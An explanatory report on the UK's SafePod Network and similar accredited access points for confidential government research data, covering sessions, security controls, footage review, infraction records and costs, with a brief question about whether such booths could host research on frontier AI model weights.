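# SafePods and other accredited access points for secure research data, and whether they could serve research on frontier model weights

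## Safe rooms, home access and the places in between

A SafePod is a small prefabricated booth, usually at a British university, where an approved researcher can work on confidential data that another organisation holds on its own computers. The University of St Andrews runs the network of 24 SafePods, and the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, pays for it. The network is part of ADR UK, the national programme for research on government records, which presents the network as a solution to the distance, time and expense that secure access used to involve.

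A data service is the organisation that holds the data and decides who may use them and from where. A safe room is a controlled room on the data service's own premises, and the researcher travels to it. Home access means remote login from the researcher's home or ordinary office, with no dedicated secure room. Accredited access points fall between these two arrangements. They are rooms, booths, desks or terminals away from the data service's premises that the service has approved in advance as places to work from. SafePods are one kind. France has a secure terminal called the SD-Box, and universities in the United States and Germany host staffed rooms.

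Much of the data comes from records that governments collect for other purposes. ADR UK's *Longitudinal Education Outcomes* describes one such dataset, LEO, which links the school, college and university records of around 38 million people in England to their later earnings, benefits and tax. Researchers see a de-identified version, without names, but people can sometimes still be identified from other details. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, gives the example of a 109-year-old man living in Brussels, who could be identified without his name. Similarly, someone who knew a neighbour's age, district and line of work might be able to find the neighbour's row in LEO and learn their pay.

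### The data stay where they are

One traditional way to share data was to send the researcher a file, perhaps on a disc, under a confidentiality agreement. Discs go missing, and the data holder cannot see what happens to a copy after it has left. British health research turned away from this practice after consultations in 2020, when, according to HDR UK's *Trusted Research*, an alliance of data holders proposed bringing the analyst to the data instead.

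A trusted research environment is a secure computing system where data stay while researchers analyse them. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, runs one called the Secure Research Service, whose datasets include LEO. ONS counted 868 active projects there in July 2026.

The researcher works on a remote computer. Her keystrokes and mouse movements travel to the data service, which sends back images of a desktop. The records, statistics software and unfinished results stay at the data service. A thin client is a stripped-down computer that displays the remote session and stores no research data. The UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) specifies thin clients for that organisation's safe room in Colchester. People who log in to the same system from elsewhere use an ordinary work computer, but they cannot download data,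 paste them into another program or print them locally.

So the data are in the same place whether the researcher is in a safe room, a SafePod or at home. The one exception is for SafePods where no remote connection is workable. According to *SPN General Overview* (Lightfoot, 2021), a data service can then consider supplying an encrypted computer or hard drive to be stored in the SafePod.

### One researcher, three routes

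Ruth, a hypothetical economist at the University of Exeter, needs the LEO dataset to study whether pupil referral units, which teach children excluded from school, raise those children's earnings as adults.

Ruth first needs permission, which is slow to get. She must complete training and gain accreditation under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Her project then goes through the stages that the Department for Education's *Accessing LEO data via the ONS SRS* (2023) sets out. ONS checks that the data she wants are proportionate to her aims, and an ethics review follows. The education department, the tax authority and the benefits department each consent or refuse, and then the project goes to an accreditation panel. She must write at least a short paragraph justifying each table of data she requests. The Department for Education's *How to apply for key DfE datasets* (2026) puts the average wait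 for LEO at 89 working days, or about four months, for applications received in 2025.

She can work in one of the ONS safe rooms, which are in Titchfield, Hampshire, and Newport, South Wales, and open on weekdays from nine to four. ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service* requires her to complete a security declaration on arrival and forbids her to use her phone except to receive a login code. The page doesn't list any identity document she must show, but the rooms are inside ONS's offices, so ONS controls who enters. Anyone who sees her screen is likely to be ONS staff or another accredited researcher.

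Exeter also has a SafePod. To use it, Ruth registers with the network, completes a short questionnaire and requests a time, which ONS confirms or declines. When she arrives, a coordinator checks her passport or driving licence and gives her a swipe card. The coordinator is a member of the university's staff who has been trained and background-checked. Ruth leaves her belongings in a locker, shuts herself in the booth, picks ONS from a menu and logs in. The booth is for one person, and a second researcher may join her only if the data service agrees. A camera records the session unless the data service asks otherwise. The important difference from the safe room is that ONS now relies on a university employee, following procedures the network wrote, to vouch for her. Lightfoot argues that a data service that has accredited one SafePod has accredited them all, because the procedures and the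 booth's design are the same everywhere.

Home access is a problem for Ruth's plan. ONS distinguishes a researcher's office from her home, and allows access from either only if her employer has signed a security agreement with it. For LEO, ADR UK lists the office as a permitted place, along with safe rooms and SafePods, but not the home, and the education department's 2023 guidance explicitly rules out home working. Suppose Ruth has a second project, which uses only data that their owners have cleared for use at home. She opens her university's laptop at the address she has registered with ONS, connects through the university's private network, and enters her password and a code from her phone. Nobody checks her identity beyond those credentials, not even by comparing her face with a photo. Anyone else in the room can see the screen.

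The University of Dundee recommends home access to its staff, citing the lack of travel or booking and the ability to work at any hour. According to O'Donnell (2021), home access to the ONS system began as a temporary measure in March 2020, when the first lockdown closed people's offices.

Whichever of these routes Ruth uses, she must submit the tables and estimates she wants to keep to the data service, which reviews them before they can leave the system. This review is called output checking. For example, if one cell in her table of average earnings by district and type of school contains a single person, the "average" in that cell is that person's salary. At the UK Data Service, two trained members of staff examine the outputs. The service releases only final results, ready for publication or a formal presentation, which avoids repeated rounds of checking.

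A checker can apply fixed rules, such as a minimum of ten people behind every cell in a table, or can treat the ten as a rule of thumb and judge each table in context. Desai and colleagues prefer the second method for research because a fixed rule blocks some harmless tables and lets through some revealing ones. The second method requires training for researchers as well as checkers.

### What changes when the researcher moves

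British data services describe all these precautions with a framework called the Five Safes. ONS devised it in 2003 to describe its own secure research facility, and other statistical agencies took it up. It divides a decision about access into five questions, which Ritchie sets out in *The ‘Five Safes’*. The answers for Ruth's LEO project are as follows.

| Part | Question | Ruth's LEO project |
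|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Ethics review, three departments' consent, accreditation panel |
| Safe people | Can the data service trust the researcher to use them properly? | Training and accreditation |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves identify someone? | Names removed; only the tables and variables she justified |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results identify someone? | Output checking |
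| Safe settings | Does the place and its technology limit unauthorised use? | Safe room, SafePod or approved office |

Only the last row depends on where the researcher sits. The SafePod Network adds its own user agreement and questionnaire, which belong under "people", but these don't replace any of the data service's requirements. Booking a booth therefore doesn't make a project acceptable if the departments think it improper, or restore a researcher's lost accreditation.

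Desai and colleagues insist on this separation. In their view, "it depends on the facility" is a bad answer to whether researchers should be allowed to study a dataset for a given purpose, because the facility's security does not change the ethics of the purpose. One should first decide whether the purpose is acceptable, assuming that a suitable facility exists, and then check whether it does. The data owner considers the five answers together only at the end, when judging whether the whole arrangement is acceptable.

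At that point strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. "Safe" here is a matter of degree. A desk at home is a less safe setting than a SafePod, but a data owner may reasonably accept it for less sensitive data. ONS applies this trade-off in its rules by giving every dataset an access level, and the most restrictive dataset in a project determines the level for the whole project. If Ruth adds one table that its owner confines to safe rooms and SafePods, she can no longer do any of the project's work from her office.

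### Why the place matters at all

Ruth's location matters even though the records never leave the server, because the session sends pictures to her screen and the software on the server can't control what happens to them there. Her husband can read them over her shoulder. She can photograph them with a phone, or turn the laptop round to show a colleague who has no accreditation. She can also lend her login. The UK Data Service records everything that users do inside its system, but if Ruth's research assistant typed the commands under her name, the log would look much the same.

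In a safe room or at home, the rules forbid users to copy anything from the screen, let people outside the project see it, or share a password. When Ruth works at home, though, the data service has little besides her word that she complies. In the SafePod, somebody has checked her passport, her phone is in a locker, and there are no passers-by to see the monitor.

The value of a secure room depends on what researchers are likely to do wrong. Desai and colleagues (2016) report that the great majority of academic users' errors were honest mistakes. The next most common problem was deliberate rule-breaking by people who found the rules inconvenient but did not want to identify anyone. They add that researchers who struggle with the analysis get frustrated and are then more tempted to share their access. On this evidence, a secure room helps mainly by making careless habits harder to keep up,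 but it can do harm if it is so inconvenient that people look for ways around it.

The same paper favours electronic monitoring and audit logs over physical supervision. It accepts that remote users have more freedom to misbehave, but says that in its authors' experience nobody regularly watches the cameras. That is a fair objection to cameras, but a weaker one to lockers and identity checks, which work at the door and need no one to watch the session. Audit logs also can't detect someone photographing the monitor with a phone.

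The remaining safeguard is punishment, and the written penalties are severe. The UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) lists sharing its most sensitive data with unauthorised users as an example of a criminal offence. It cites a statute under which disclosing personal information can lead to two years in prison. It also reports that ONS intends always to seek prosecution unless the disclosure was unintentional and self-reported, or the user has an unambiguous defence of reasonable belief. Yet Desai and colleagues knew of no national statistics agency that had ever pursued a criminal case against a researcher. In their experience, people worry much more about losing funding or access to data. All these penalties depend on someone noticing the breach, which is hard when it happens in a private home.

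### From records to models

The same arrangement might suit research on the weights of AI models. A model such as those behind ChatGPT consists largely of its weights, an enormous set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models, often called frontier models, secret. Most outsiders can only send such a model text and read its replies. Some safety research depends on white-box access, which lets a researcher inspect or change the model's internal workings, for instance by recording the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to an answer. The developer could provide this access by giving the researcher a copy of the weights,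 or by running the researcher's instructions on its own machines and returning only the measurements.

Ruth is in a similar position with LEO. The departments will not give her the file, but she can study it because they have approved her, her project and the place where she sits. Could an access point like this let outsiders study a model whose owner will not release it?

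## How a SafePod session is secured

Whether a SafePod could secure research on frontier model weights depends on which researcher actions it prevents and which it only discourages or records. Most of the evidence comes from the rulebooks St Andrews writes for SafePods, and some comes from an outside evaluation of ADR UK.

### The booth

A SafePod is about 2.66 metres wide, 3.33 metres deep and 2.35 metres high, with roughly the floor area of a small bedroom. Lightfoot describes two separate compartments. Ruth works in the researcher area, which has a desk, monitors, a keyboard and mouse, a whiteboard panel and a camera. The secure service area is a locked cupboard on the outside of the booth. It holds the computer that connects to the data service and the equipment that runs the door and the camera. Only a coordinator may open the cupboard, so Ruth can't reach the computer she is using.

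A fire alarm or an emergency alarm unlocks the booth door automatically, and staff keep an override key nearby. Ruth can also leave whenever she likes. The network warns that some booths get hot in summer and advises regular breaks, so the door may open several times in a long session, each time with confidential data on a screen a few steps away.

### One session from start to finish

Ruth already has permission to use LEO, so she next registers with the SafePod Network, which she does once. The *SPN User Policy and Agreement* (2022) normally requires a university or other work email address, and it requires her to register under the name on her passport or driving licence. She then accepts the user agreement and passes the questionnaire.

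To book, she chooses a booth, a time and the data service she wants to reach. The same form covers unusual requests, such as a second researcher, a named book, pen and paper, or use of the whiteboard. ONS decides on each request and should reply within three working days. At Lancaster University, which also hosts a SafePod, the coordinators see a booking request only after the data service has approved it. Ruth then receives a confirmation email that lists what she may take inside and whether ONS requires camera footage of the session. Conditions can differ between bookings, so the coordinator works from this email as well as the general rules.

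The coordinator checks the booth's security before Ruth arrives and records the check on the network's website, where ONS can see it. Under the SafePod Network's *Booking Terms and Conditions*, the coordinator can cancel the session if Ruth is 15 minutes late and hasn't sent word, or 30 minutes late if she has. When she arrives, she hands over her passport or driving licence, and the coordinator confirms that it is valid, that the name matches the booking and that the photograph matches her face. The coordinator won't accept a photocopy and will turn her away if she doesn't have the original.

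The coordinator gives the researcher a swipe card for the door and a code for the locker on the outside of the booth. If this is her first visit, the coordinator also shows her the alarms, the lighting and the viewer for seeing who is at the door.

She may take in her purse, her keys and her identity documents. Her phone, smartwatch, laptop and notebook go in the locker unless ONS has authorised them. For phones, a data service can choose among three rules:

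- The phone stays out of the booth.
- Ruth may carry it in but must step outside to use it.
- Ruth may use it inside.

A data service that sends login codes by text can let the researcher bring her phone in, but only to receive them. She has to memorise her password. If she wants a written reminder, she normally leaves it in the locker and goes out to read it.

Once Ruth has shut the door, she can log in, and from then on the coordinator may not enter. When she picks ONS from the menu, the booth's computer opens a virtual private network, an encrypted link across the internet, to the ONS login page. The menu asks for a second confirmation to prevent her from connecting to the wrong data service by accident. The SafePod Network treats connecting to a service that her booking doesn't cover as a serious breach. If her password fails, she calls ONS on the booth's telephone, which she may use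 only to call a short list of numbers or in an emergency. A data service can have the telephone removed before she arrives.

When the researcher takes a break, she takes the swipe card with her and makes sure the door has locked. ONS decides whether she must log out or can just suspend the session. She can leave a long calculation running overnight if ONS agrees and she has booked the booth for the following day, so that nobody else sits down in front of her work.

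At the end of the session, the coordinator comes back to the booth. Ruth wipes the whiteboard, shows any books she used and returns the card, and the coordinator does a closing security check.

### Three ways to reach the data

The session above uses the network link, which is the usual arrangement. St Andrews supplies the computer in the cupboard and the encrypted connection, and the data service supplies the remote desktop. The service typically does this through commercial software such as Citrix, which it would need for home access anyway.

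A data service can instead send its own thin client, which the coordinator installs before the session. The data service is then responsible for the connection's security, pays to transport the machine and must keep its software up to date, but it doesn't have to trust a computer that St Andrews configured. A service that wanted its own machine permanently in every SafePod would have to supply and maintain 24 of them, and would lose much of the convenience of a shared network.

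The remaining option, an encrypted computer or hard drive kept in the booth, changes the risk considerably, because a burglar could steal the research records themselves, protected only by the encryption. With the network link or a data service's thin client, a burglar who forced the cupboard would find a computer with no research records on it. A 2019 SafePod Network brochure says that a SafePod holds no data, and the UK Data Service (2021) tells its users the same, which is true unless the data is stored locally. ADR UK's *SafePod Network* still lists local access as possible if a data service wants it.

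### Who answers for what

Four parties share the work of a session, and each can fail in its own way.

| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| University of St Andrews | Booth design; the network link and its security tests; repairs; the camera system; the user agreement and breaches of it |
| Host organisation | Opening the booth from ten to four on weekdays at least, to outsiders as well as its own staff; power and local internet; someone to answer the emergency alarm; at least two coordinators |
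| Coordinator | Security checks before and after each session; identity check; swipe card and locker; induction; incident reports |
| Data service | Who may use which data, and on what conditions; each booking; login details; output checking; penalties that affect access to its data |

The identity check is only as reliable as the coordinator who does it. Her background check includes a basic disclosure, the lowest level of British criminal record check. She may also know Ruth, which would make impersonation less likely but could also make her less inclined to ask what is in Ruth's jacket.

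St Andrews may also use camera footage to check whether a host has carried out its duties (Milne and Lightfoot, 2022, *CCTV Governance Statement*). The camera records coordinators, technicians and cleaners whenever they go inside.

Legal responsibility for the footage depends on why it was recorded. If ONS requires a recording as a condition of access, ONS is responsible under data protection law for how it uses the images. It must put the requirement in its agreement with Ruth and give her a privacy notice. St Andrews is separately responsible for recordings it makes to protect the booths and enforce its own agreement.

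### One accreditation for all the booths

Before a data service lets people see its records in another organisation's building, it has to check the walls, lock, computer, network connection and staff. If every university built its own secure room, ONS would have to repeat these checks for each one. SafePods avoid most of this repetition because they share one specification, St Andrews supplies the same computer system to each, and every coordinator follows the same procedures. ONS can examine the arrangement once and apply what it learns to the booths in both Exeter and St Andrews.

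A standard booth can still have a careless coordinator or a broken lock, so the network lets data services look up the security checks for each booking, along with each booth's incident reports and its record of faults and maintenance. The single accreditation covers the design, and these records help a data service see whether a particular host is keeping to it.

Even with accreditation, the data service decides which of its datasets people may use from a SafePod, and it can decline or cancel any individual booking.

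It is difficult for an outsider to judge how good the design is. The SafePod Network's *Policies* page lists the coordinator manuals and summaries of a physical security assessment and a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the computer system, but the network does not publish any of these documents. Its 2019 brochure describes the security controls as aligned with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but an organisation can call itself aligned without the independent audit that certification involves. The better evidence is that at least six data services have joined, including ONS and the Scottish Government. They would take much of the blame for a leak, so they have good reason to look closely before they agree.

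Uniformity also creates a risk, because a weakness in the network's computer or a gap in the coordinators' procedure would probably exist in all 24 booths.

To a researcher, the standard booth should feel like the safe room it replaces. Mike Adkins, an education researcher at the University of Nottingham, told UKSG (2022), an association of librarians and publishers, that it "really does replicate the experience of using a Safe Room". He had used ONS data for almost a decade, but he is only one user, and his remark is about the experience of working there rather than how hard it would be to cheat.

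### What the controls can stop

The door stops strangers from walking in. It does much less to stop Ruth from letting someone in from inside or lending her card to a colleague. The user agreement forbids both, but the lock can't verify who is holding the card. If a researcher wants to let somebody in, the door is only a deterrent, because an unauthorised visitor would appear on camera.

The monitor switches off automatically when the SafePod door opens, so a student walking past sees a dark screen even if Ruth forgot to lock her session. This protection does not depend on her effort or goodwill. At the network's newer SafePoint desk, the researcher wears a tag that turns the monitors off when she walks away. Once the SafePod door has closed again, the screen protection does not stop a person already inside from viewing the data, or a camera from recording the monitor while Ruth is working.

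The computer in the cupboard is "hardened", which generally means that its managers have removed or disabled functions that the job doesn't need. Because it is locked away, Ruth can't replace it with her own machine or install a program that records the screen. She might be able to do either at home, where she has the laptop all day. Some logins require a USB stick, which the coordinator asks about on arrival, so storage devices are sometimes inside the booth. The main thing stopping Ruth from saving LEO to a stick is the trusted research environment's block on downloads, since hardening alone doesn't keep the data in.

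The coordinator stops anyone who has borrowed or stolen Ruth's password from using it in a SafePod unless they also look like her passport photograph. The coordinator is less able to keep out phones and notes. She asks Ruth to declare any books, writing materials or devices that ONS has approved, and checks the books against ONS's list, but the procedure doesn't include searching pockets or bags, so she may not find a phone in Ruth's coat.

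After the login, the coordinator can't look inside the SafePod. This is sensible, because the coordinator has no permission to see LEO and would become an unauthorised viewer by stepping in. But it means that the one trained person in the building is outside the whole time the data are on the screen.

The camera covers that period, but it can't stop Ruth from taking a photograph, and she may have sent the picture abroad before anyone sees the footage. The camera deters her if she believes someone will watch the footage, and anyone who does watch it can detect what she did. How much security it adds therefore depends on who watches the recordings and how soon.

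### Who watches the footage

Under the network's 2021 rules, a data service could ask St Andrews to turn the camera off for a session. Since 2022, St Andrews has recorded the inside of the booths around the clock for its own purposes, and a data service decides only whether it also wants footage. If it does, its authorised staff can watch live through the network's system or request a recording, which St Andrews encrypts before sending.

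The network doesn't require anyone to watch a session live. Lightfoot leaves each data service to decide whether to have staff on duty during a booking, and suggests only that someone be available at the start in case the researcher can't log in.

Kendall, Martinescu and colleagues (2024) report in *Interim evaluation of Administrative Data Research UK* that the footage is reviewed weekly. The consultancies Oxford Insights and Lateral Economics carried out the evaluation for ADR UK's public funder. Supervision of a SafePod session may therefore consist of someone watching the recording days later. If Ruth photographed her screen on a Monday morning, several days might pass before anyone noticed. Weekly review is still more scrutiny than Desai and colleagues knew of in secure rooms.

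Kendall and colleagues call the monitoring efficient, but they don't explain how much of the footage reviewers watch. A booth used for all of its minimum opening hours would produce 30 hours of recording a week, and 24 booths would produce 720, though real use may be well below that. Even so, reviewers probably skip through the recordings or sample them, and a phone taken out for three seconds is easy to miss at high speed.

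St Andrews planned to help the reviewers with software that would scan the footage for suspicious behaviour, such as a phone in the booth, and flag the session for a person to examine. Milne and Lightfoot announced that this would begin in September 2022. In November 2025, however, the SafePod Network's *Behaviour recognition software* page stated that no SafePod had the software, so detection still depends on a person noticing the behaviour.

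The system normally deletes footage after 30 days unless somebody suspects a breach or has asked for a copy. That leaves plenty of time for a weekly review. But if a photograph of LEO records surfaced online two months after Ruth's session, the recording that could identify her would probably be gone, and investigators would have to rely on the booking records and the data service's logs.

When a reviewer spots something, St Andrews checks it against the conditions for that booking, because a phone on the desk, for example, may be allowed in some sessions but not others. If the conditions appear to have been broken, St Andrews notifies the data service, which can examine still images from the recording. The user agreement also allows St Andrews to suspend the researcher's account and cancel her future bookings during the investigation.

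The outcome can range from advice or retraining to a permanent ban from the network. Ruth could appeal to the network's advisory board, and members whose organisations took part in the original decision would not hear the appeal. ONS can also impose its own penalty, and St Andrews may tell her university, its funder and other data services what she did. This last power is probably much of the reason the camera deters misuse, because a breach in one booth could damage Ruth's standing with every organisation whose data she hopes to use.

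### The infraction record

Kendall and colleagues looked for two kinds of failure. The more serious was a breach of personal data grave enough to report to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and they found no evidence of any. This is reassuring about large or visible leaks but less so about small ones, because an organisation can report only what it has discovered. If Ruth took a photograph and kept it to herself, the only trace would be in the footage.

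The evaluators also looked for infractions, and did find some. An infraction is a breach of the rules for using the booth, whether or not any data leaked. Their examples are bringing in notes and using a mobile phone. They state that none of the recorded incidents leaked data beyond the people meant to see it. After the weekly review, the network passes each case to the data service concerned, which decides what to do and usually suspends the researcher's account. The evaluators heard that resolving a case takes less than a week.

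The records go back only to the end of 2021. Kendall and colleagues write that the ratio of incidents to sessions over that time was "clearly not rising", but their text gives no totals or rate. Their description would fit an infraction in one session out of ten or one in a thousand, and those rates would suggest very different things about how seriously researchers take the rules.

A steady ratio could also have several explanations. Researchers may be behaving about as well as before, they may be behaving better while reviewers get better at catching breaches, or they may have learned where the camera can't see. The network had been sending users reminders, which could have reduced forgetfulness without affecting anyone who breaks the rules on purpose.

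The number of recorded incidents depends partly on what the rules prohibit. A researcher who arrives with a page of code, or a list explaining the variables in the dataset, is probably trying to get her work done. Kendall and colleagues report that the network was considering a change to its restrictions on such material, partly to make the booths more pleasant to use, and they expected the change to reduce the number of incidents as well. The count would then fall even if researchers brought in the same material as before.

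Still, the record shows that the reviewers find incidents and that the data services act on them, which makes the threat of suspension credible. One interviewee in the evaluation doubted that data services would have the resources to identify such incidents without the network. The forgotten phones and smuggled notes also fit Desai and colleagues' account of how researchers usually go wrong.

In the evaluators' survey, 87.5% of data owners were very or extremely satisfied with ADR UK's security processes. That could be as few as seven people out of eight, and the question covered the whole programme, not just SafePods.

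### Why the record can't rank booths against homes

The infraction record can't show whether researchers are less likely to leak data from a SafePod than from home, mainly because only the SafePod sessions are filmed. Suppose researchers hold 1,000 sessions in SafePods and 1,000 at home, and photograph the screen in two of the SafePod sessions and twenty of the home ones. If the weekly review catches both SafePod cases, the official record will show two infractions for SafePods and none for homes, so SafePods will look worse even though they were safer.

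Even with a camera in Ruth's kitchen, counts of infractions at home and in a SafePod would measure different things. A phone beside the keyboard can be an infraction in a SafePod, but Ruth needs one at home to receive her login code. A handwritten list of variable names breaks SafePod rules unless the data service has approved it, whereas at home she has her notebooks around her. The comparison would have to use acts that matter in both places, such as photographing the screen or showing it to someone without permission, and the published record doesn't separate these from forgotten phones and scraps of paper.

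The users and the data also differ, since researchers can't use LEO and some other sensitive datasets at home. These differences could affect the number of infractions independently of the booth. SafePods would have fewer if sensitive data make people more careful, or more if tighter restrictions make people more frustrated.

The absence of reportable breaches also gives no reason to prefer SafePods to other places of access. Kendall and colleagues' finding of no known breaches wasn't confined to SafePods, and researchers also reach trusted research environments from offices and homes.

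The case for a SafePod therefore has to rest on how it works. Its monitor turns itself off, which stops passers-by from reading the screen, and a coordinator checks passports, which will usually stop an impostor. A researcher working at home has neither safeguard. These are good reasons to expect fewer accidental disclosures and less password sharing, but they give much less reason to expect that a SafePod would stop a determined researcher with a hidden phone. The SafePod has a camera, which the researcher's home lacks, but somebody might check the footage only the following week, if at all.

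Better evidence may come from SafePack, a portable case for offices and homes that the SafePod Network is developing. According to the network's *Secure data access Services* page, it is expected to launch in 2026 and contains the network's computer system, a camera, screen protection and location tracking. The researcher plugs in her own monitor and keyboard. If St Andrews reviewed SafePack footage in the same way as footage from the booths, it could compare the infraction rates for the two. However, the SafePack rate would come from homes with a camera, and people who know they are being filmed may behave better than Ruth does alone with her laptop.

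## What SafePods cost, and the cheaper SafePoint desk

A SafePod protects data better than a researcher's home does, but someone has to pay for the booth, the computer and the staff who check passports. St Andrews has published the size of its main grant and indicative prices for SafePoint, the secure desk it now offers to new hosts, but it doesn't appear to have published the price of a SafePod.

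### From the first call to the last booth

In October 2017 the network was called the Micro Safe Settings Network and had no booths. The University of St Andrews announced a £1.5 million grant from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) to create and manage it in *Funding available for remote access to sensitive data* (2017). The university argued that only a few places in the country had safe rooms because they cost a lot to build and maintain. Organisations that wanted a booth had less than three weeks to express an interest.

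The university invited applications again in April 2019, this time under the present name. Its announcement of the SafePod Network again reported £1.5 million from the ESRC. This was probably the same grant, since the funder, sum and purpose match, although the university didn't say so. According to RESEARCHconnect's *ESRC Call for SafePod Network Applications*, the booths would go to universities and other organisations with national research funding.

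The network launched in September 2021 with booths at Nottingham, Oxford, Exeter and York. At the time, the University of Nottingham's *SafePod now available for bookings* gave the plan as 25 locations by the end of 2022. Openings continued through 2023, and that December Lightfoot (2023), in *SafePod Network completes installation programme across the UK*, announced "the final of 23". St Andrews then opened another, which the SafePod Network's *University of St Andrews SafePod now available!* describes as the 24th and final booth. The programme took more than six years from the first call and finished one booth short of the plan.

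Some of the 24 SafePods are no longer in service at their original sites. On 26 March 2026 the SafePod Network (2026) listed 22 live SafePods, with another due to open at Aston University in May. The University of the Highlands and Islands, whose booth opened in April 2023, and The National Archives were earlier sites but were missing from the list. The network's *Opportunity to host a SafePod* also advertised a booth for relocation, so Aston may be getting a second-hand one. A host that loses interest in a prefabricated booth can pass it on, which is an advantage over a purpose-built safe room.

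### Why £60,000 is not the price of a booth

Dividing £1.5 million by the 25 planned booths gives £60,000 each, but the actual cost per booth could be higher or lower.

This figure could be too high because the grant was for creating and managing a whole network. St Andrews had to build a booking website, write the procedures, run the firewall and the camera system, and staff a support service. If a third of the money had gone on this work, £40,000 would have been left for each booth.

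It could be too low because the hosts probably paid part of the cost themselves. In its 2019 brochure, the SafePod Network offered a first round of funding to help organisations "purchase" a SafePod, and Lightfoot later defined a host as an organisation that had purchased and installed one. In *SafePod*, Lancaster University credits its own Data Science Institute with funding its SafePod, but in another notice the university reports that two of its academics secured ESRC funding for it. Both accounts can be true if the university and the ESRC split the cost. If each paid £40,000, for example, the SafePod would have cost £80,000.

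The booth subsidies may not have come out of the £1.5 million. The ESRC could have given St Andrews that sum to run the network and paid for the booths from another budget. The brochure, the two calls and Lancaster's notices don't show which budget was used, and none of them gives the price of a booth, the host's share or the yearly running costs.

### What the host keeps paying

Hosts also have to provide staff time, starting with the installation. Jane Grogan, a research librarian at Nottingham, wrote in a UKSG article on the SafePod Network that the university needed senior academics to sponsor the project and help from its IT and network security staff, electricians, fire and safety officers, estates department and library. She called it "a significant project management challenge", though a SafePod holds only one desk.

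After that, Grogan wrote, the host's continuing cost is mainly staffing. Coordinators must be free at the start and end of every session, so the library has to plan rotas around the bookings. By Lightfoot's count, the network had 160 coordinators at the end of 2023, or about seven for each of the 23 booths, though the rules require only two. The larger teams presumably cover holidays, sickness and the coordinators' other duties. Most of this cost is part of library salaries, so a host might struggle to put a figure on it.

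St Andrews also has continuing costs. It has given the booths second monitors and, according to the SafePod Network's *New SafePod IT system installation dates*, scheduled a replacement computer system for them in four phases. A standard design saves money on planning an upgrade, but technicians still have to install it at sites from Exeter to Aberdeen.

### A desk in a room the host already has

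In December 2023, as the booth programme was ending, Lightfoot announced a cheaper design called SafePoint in response to growing demand. He expected to invite applications in early 2024, but they opened more than a year later, in March 2025, with ADR UK's *Secure data access opportunity from the SafePod Network* (2025).

A SafePoint is a custom-built desk in a room that the network has approved. The saving probably comes mostly from the room. A SafePod has its own walls, door lock, lighting and ventilation, and electricians must connect it to the building's fire alarm, whereas a SafePoint host already has all of these. The SafePod Network's *SafePoint Information and Application Procedures* asks for a suitable room, a network socket and a power socket. The room and its door must meet physical security standards that the network sets out in a separate ownership policy, and a host whose room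 falls short must pay for the alterations.

The SafePoint desk comes in two models. The SingleDesk is about 2.3 metres wide and 1.1 metres deep, less than a third of a SafePod's floor area, and weighs about 380 kilograms. It seats one researcher, or two working on the same project. The MultiDesk weighs twice as much and measures about 2.8 by 2.3 metres. It has a workstation on each side of a partition, so two projects can use it at once. A motor can lower the partition into the desk, which lets up to four people on a single project work across the desk or swivel the monitors and gather at one end.

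This answers a complaint from Mike Adkins, the Nottingham researcher who liked his SafePod but told Grogan that its only real downside was the limit of one person, or two sharing a single terminal. A team of four that wanted to look at the same LEO results together would not fit in a SafePod, and could not meet in a café instead.

Both desks have a camera, a locker and a pair of 34-inch monitors. The computer is locked away, as in a SafePod. A screen barrier surrounds the workstation to stop people nearby from reading the monitors, and a motion sensor protects the display when the researcher moves away. The host must also appoint coordinators and a senior member of staff to take overall responsibility, as for a SafePod.

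### Three ways to buy one

The prices come from *SafePoint Information and Application Procedures* (Lightfoot, 2025), the guide for organisations that want a desk. Suppose Ruth's university, Exeter, wants one in addition to its SafePod.

The cheapest option for Exeter is a grant that pays half the price of the desk and all its running costs. In return, Exeter must let researchers from other organisations use it. The network's advisory board would consider demand at Exeter and nearby, whether researchers need to work in groups, and whether the region already has enough access. Lightfoot gives the host's contribution for each model, and the stated 50% subsidy implies that the full price is twice that amount.

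| Desk | Host's indicative contribution | Full desk price implied by a 50% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| SingleDesk | £6,000 | £12,000 |
| MultiDesk | £9,000 | £18,000 |
| MultiDesk with enhanced funding | £6,000 | Does not apply, because the subsidy is larger |

These prices are inferred, as the network doesn't quote them. They may exclude the monitors, computer and furniture, which Lightfoot mentions separately from the desk. If the MultiDesk costs £18,000, the enhanced grant would cover two-thirds of it. The network offers only a limited number of these grants, to organisations that can show both high demand and a need for collaborative work.

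Exeter would pay more than £6,000, because the host is also responsible for VAT and any changes to the room. VAT at the standard 20% on a £12,000 desk would add £2,400, bringing the total to £8,400 before any other costs. Under the guide's main text, the host also pays for delivery and installation, but the appendix includes both in the grant. A university would need to settle this before it set a budget. It would also need enough cash to pay the manufacturer's invoice before claiming the money back from St Andrews.

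If Ruth were applying to the ESRC for a research grant anyway, she could instead include the whole cost of a SafePoint in her application. The desk would then belong to her project, and Exeter would not have to share it. To ask for a MultiDesk, she would have to show that three or four people needed to work together or that the project needed two separate workstations. The quote would cover two years of running costs. After that she would need a service agreement with the network, renewable every two years, so for a five-year project she would have to budget for renewals and inflation from the start.

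The remaining option is for the host to buy the desk outright and use it for its own research. The host then pays for everything, including the service agreement after the first two years. The network reviews the types of data and the research topics before it agrees to the sale. Lightfoot invites readers to ask for a quote but gives no prices for either of these two routes, so the yearly running cost of a SafePoint is as unclear as that of a SafePod.

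### What the desk gives up

The network describes SafePoint's security controls as "similar" to a SafePod's. Most are, but the barrier around a SafePoint desk is weaker than a SafePod's four walls and door.

The clearest difference is in how the screen is protected. A SafePod's screen protection responds to the door, while a SafePoint's responds only to the researcher leaving. If a colleague walks behind the researcher while she is at a SafePoint desk, nothing in the published design would darken the screen. Retractable barriers help keep other people away from the desk, but they are easier to get past than a locked door.

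The desk is also only about 1.6 metres high, including its screen barrier. This should hide the monitors from anyone sitting nearby, but a tall person standing close to the barrier could probably see over it. That matters less if only accredited researchers and coordinators can enter the room, since they have training and a career to protect, though they probably wouldn't have permission to see Ruth's data. Being overheard is a smaller problem. Four colleagues discussing their results around a MultiDesk may be audible at the next desk, whereas a SafePod has felt-covered acoustic panels and usually holds one person working silently.

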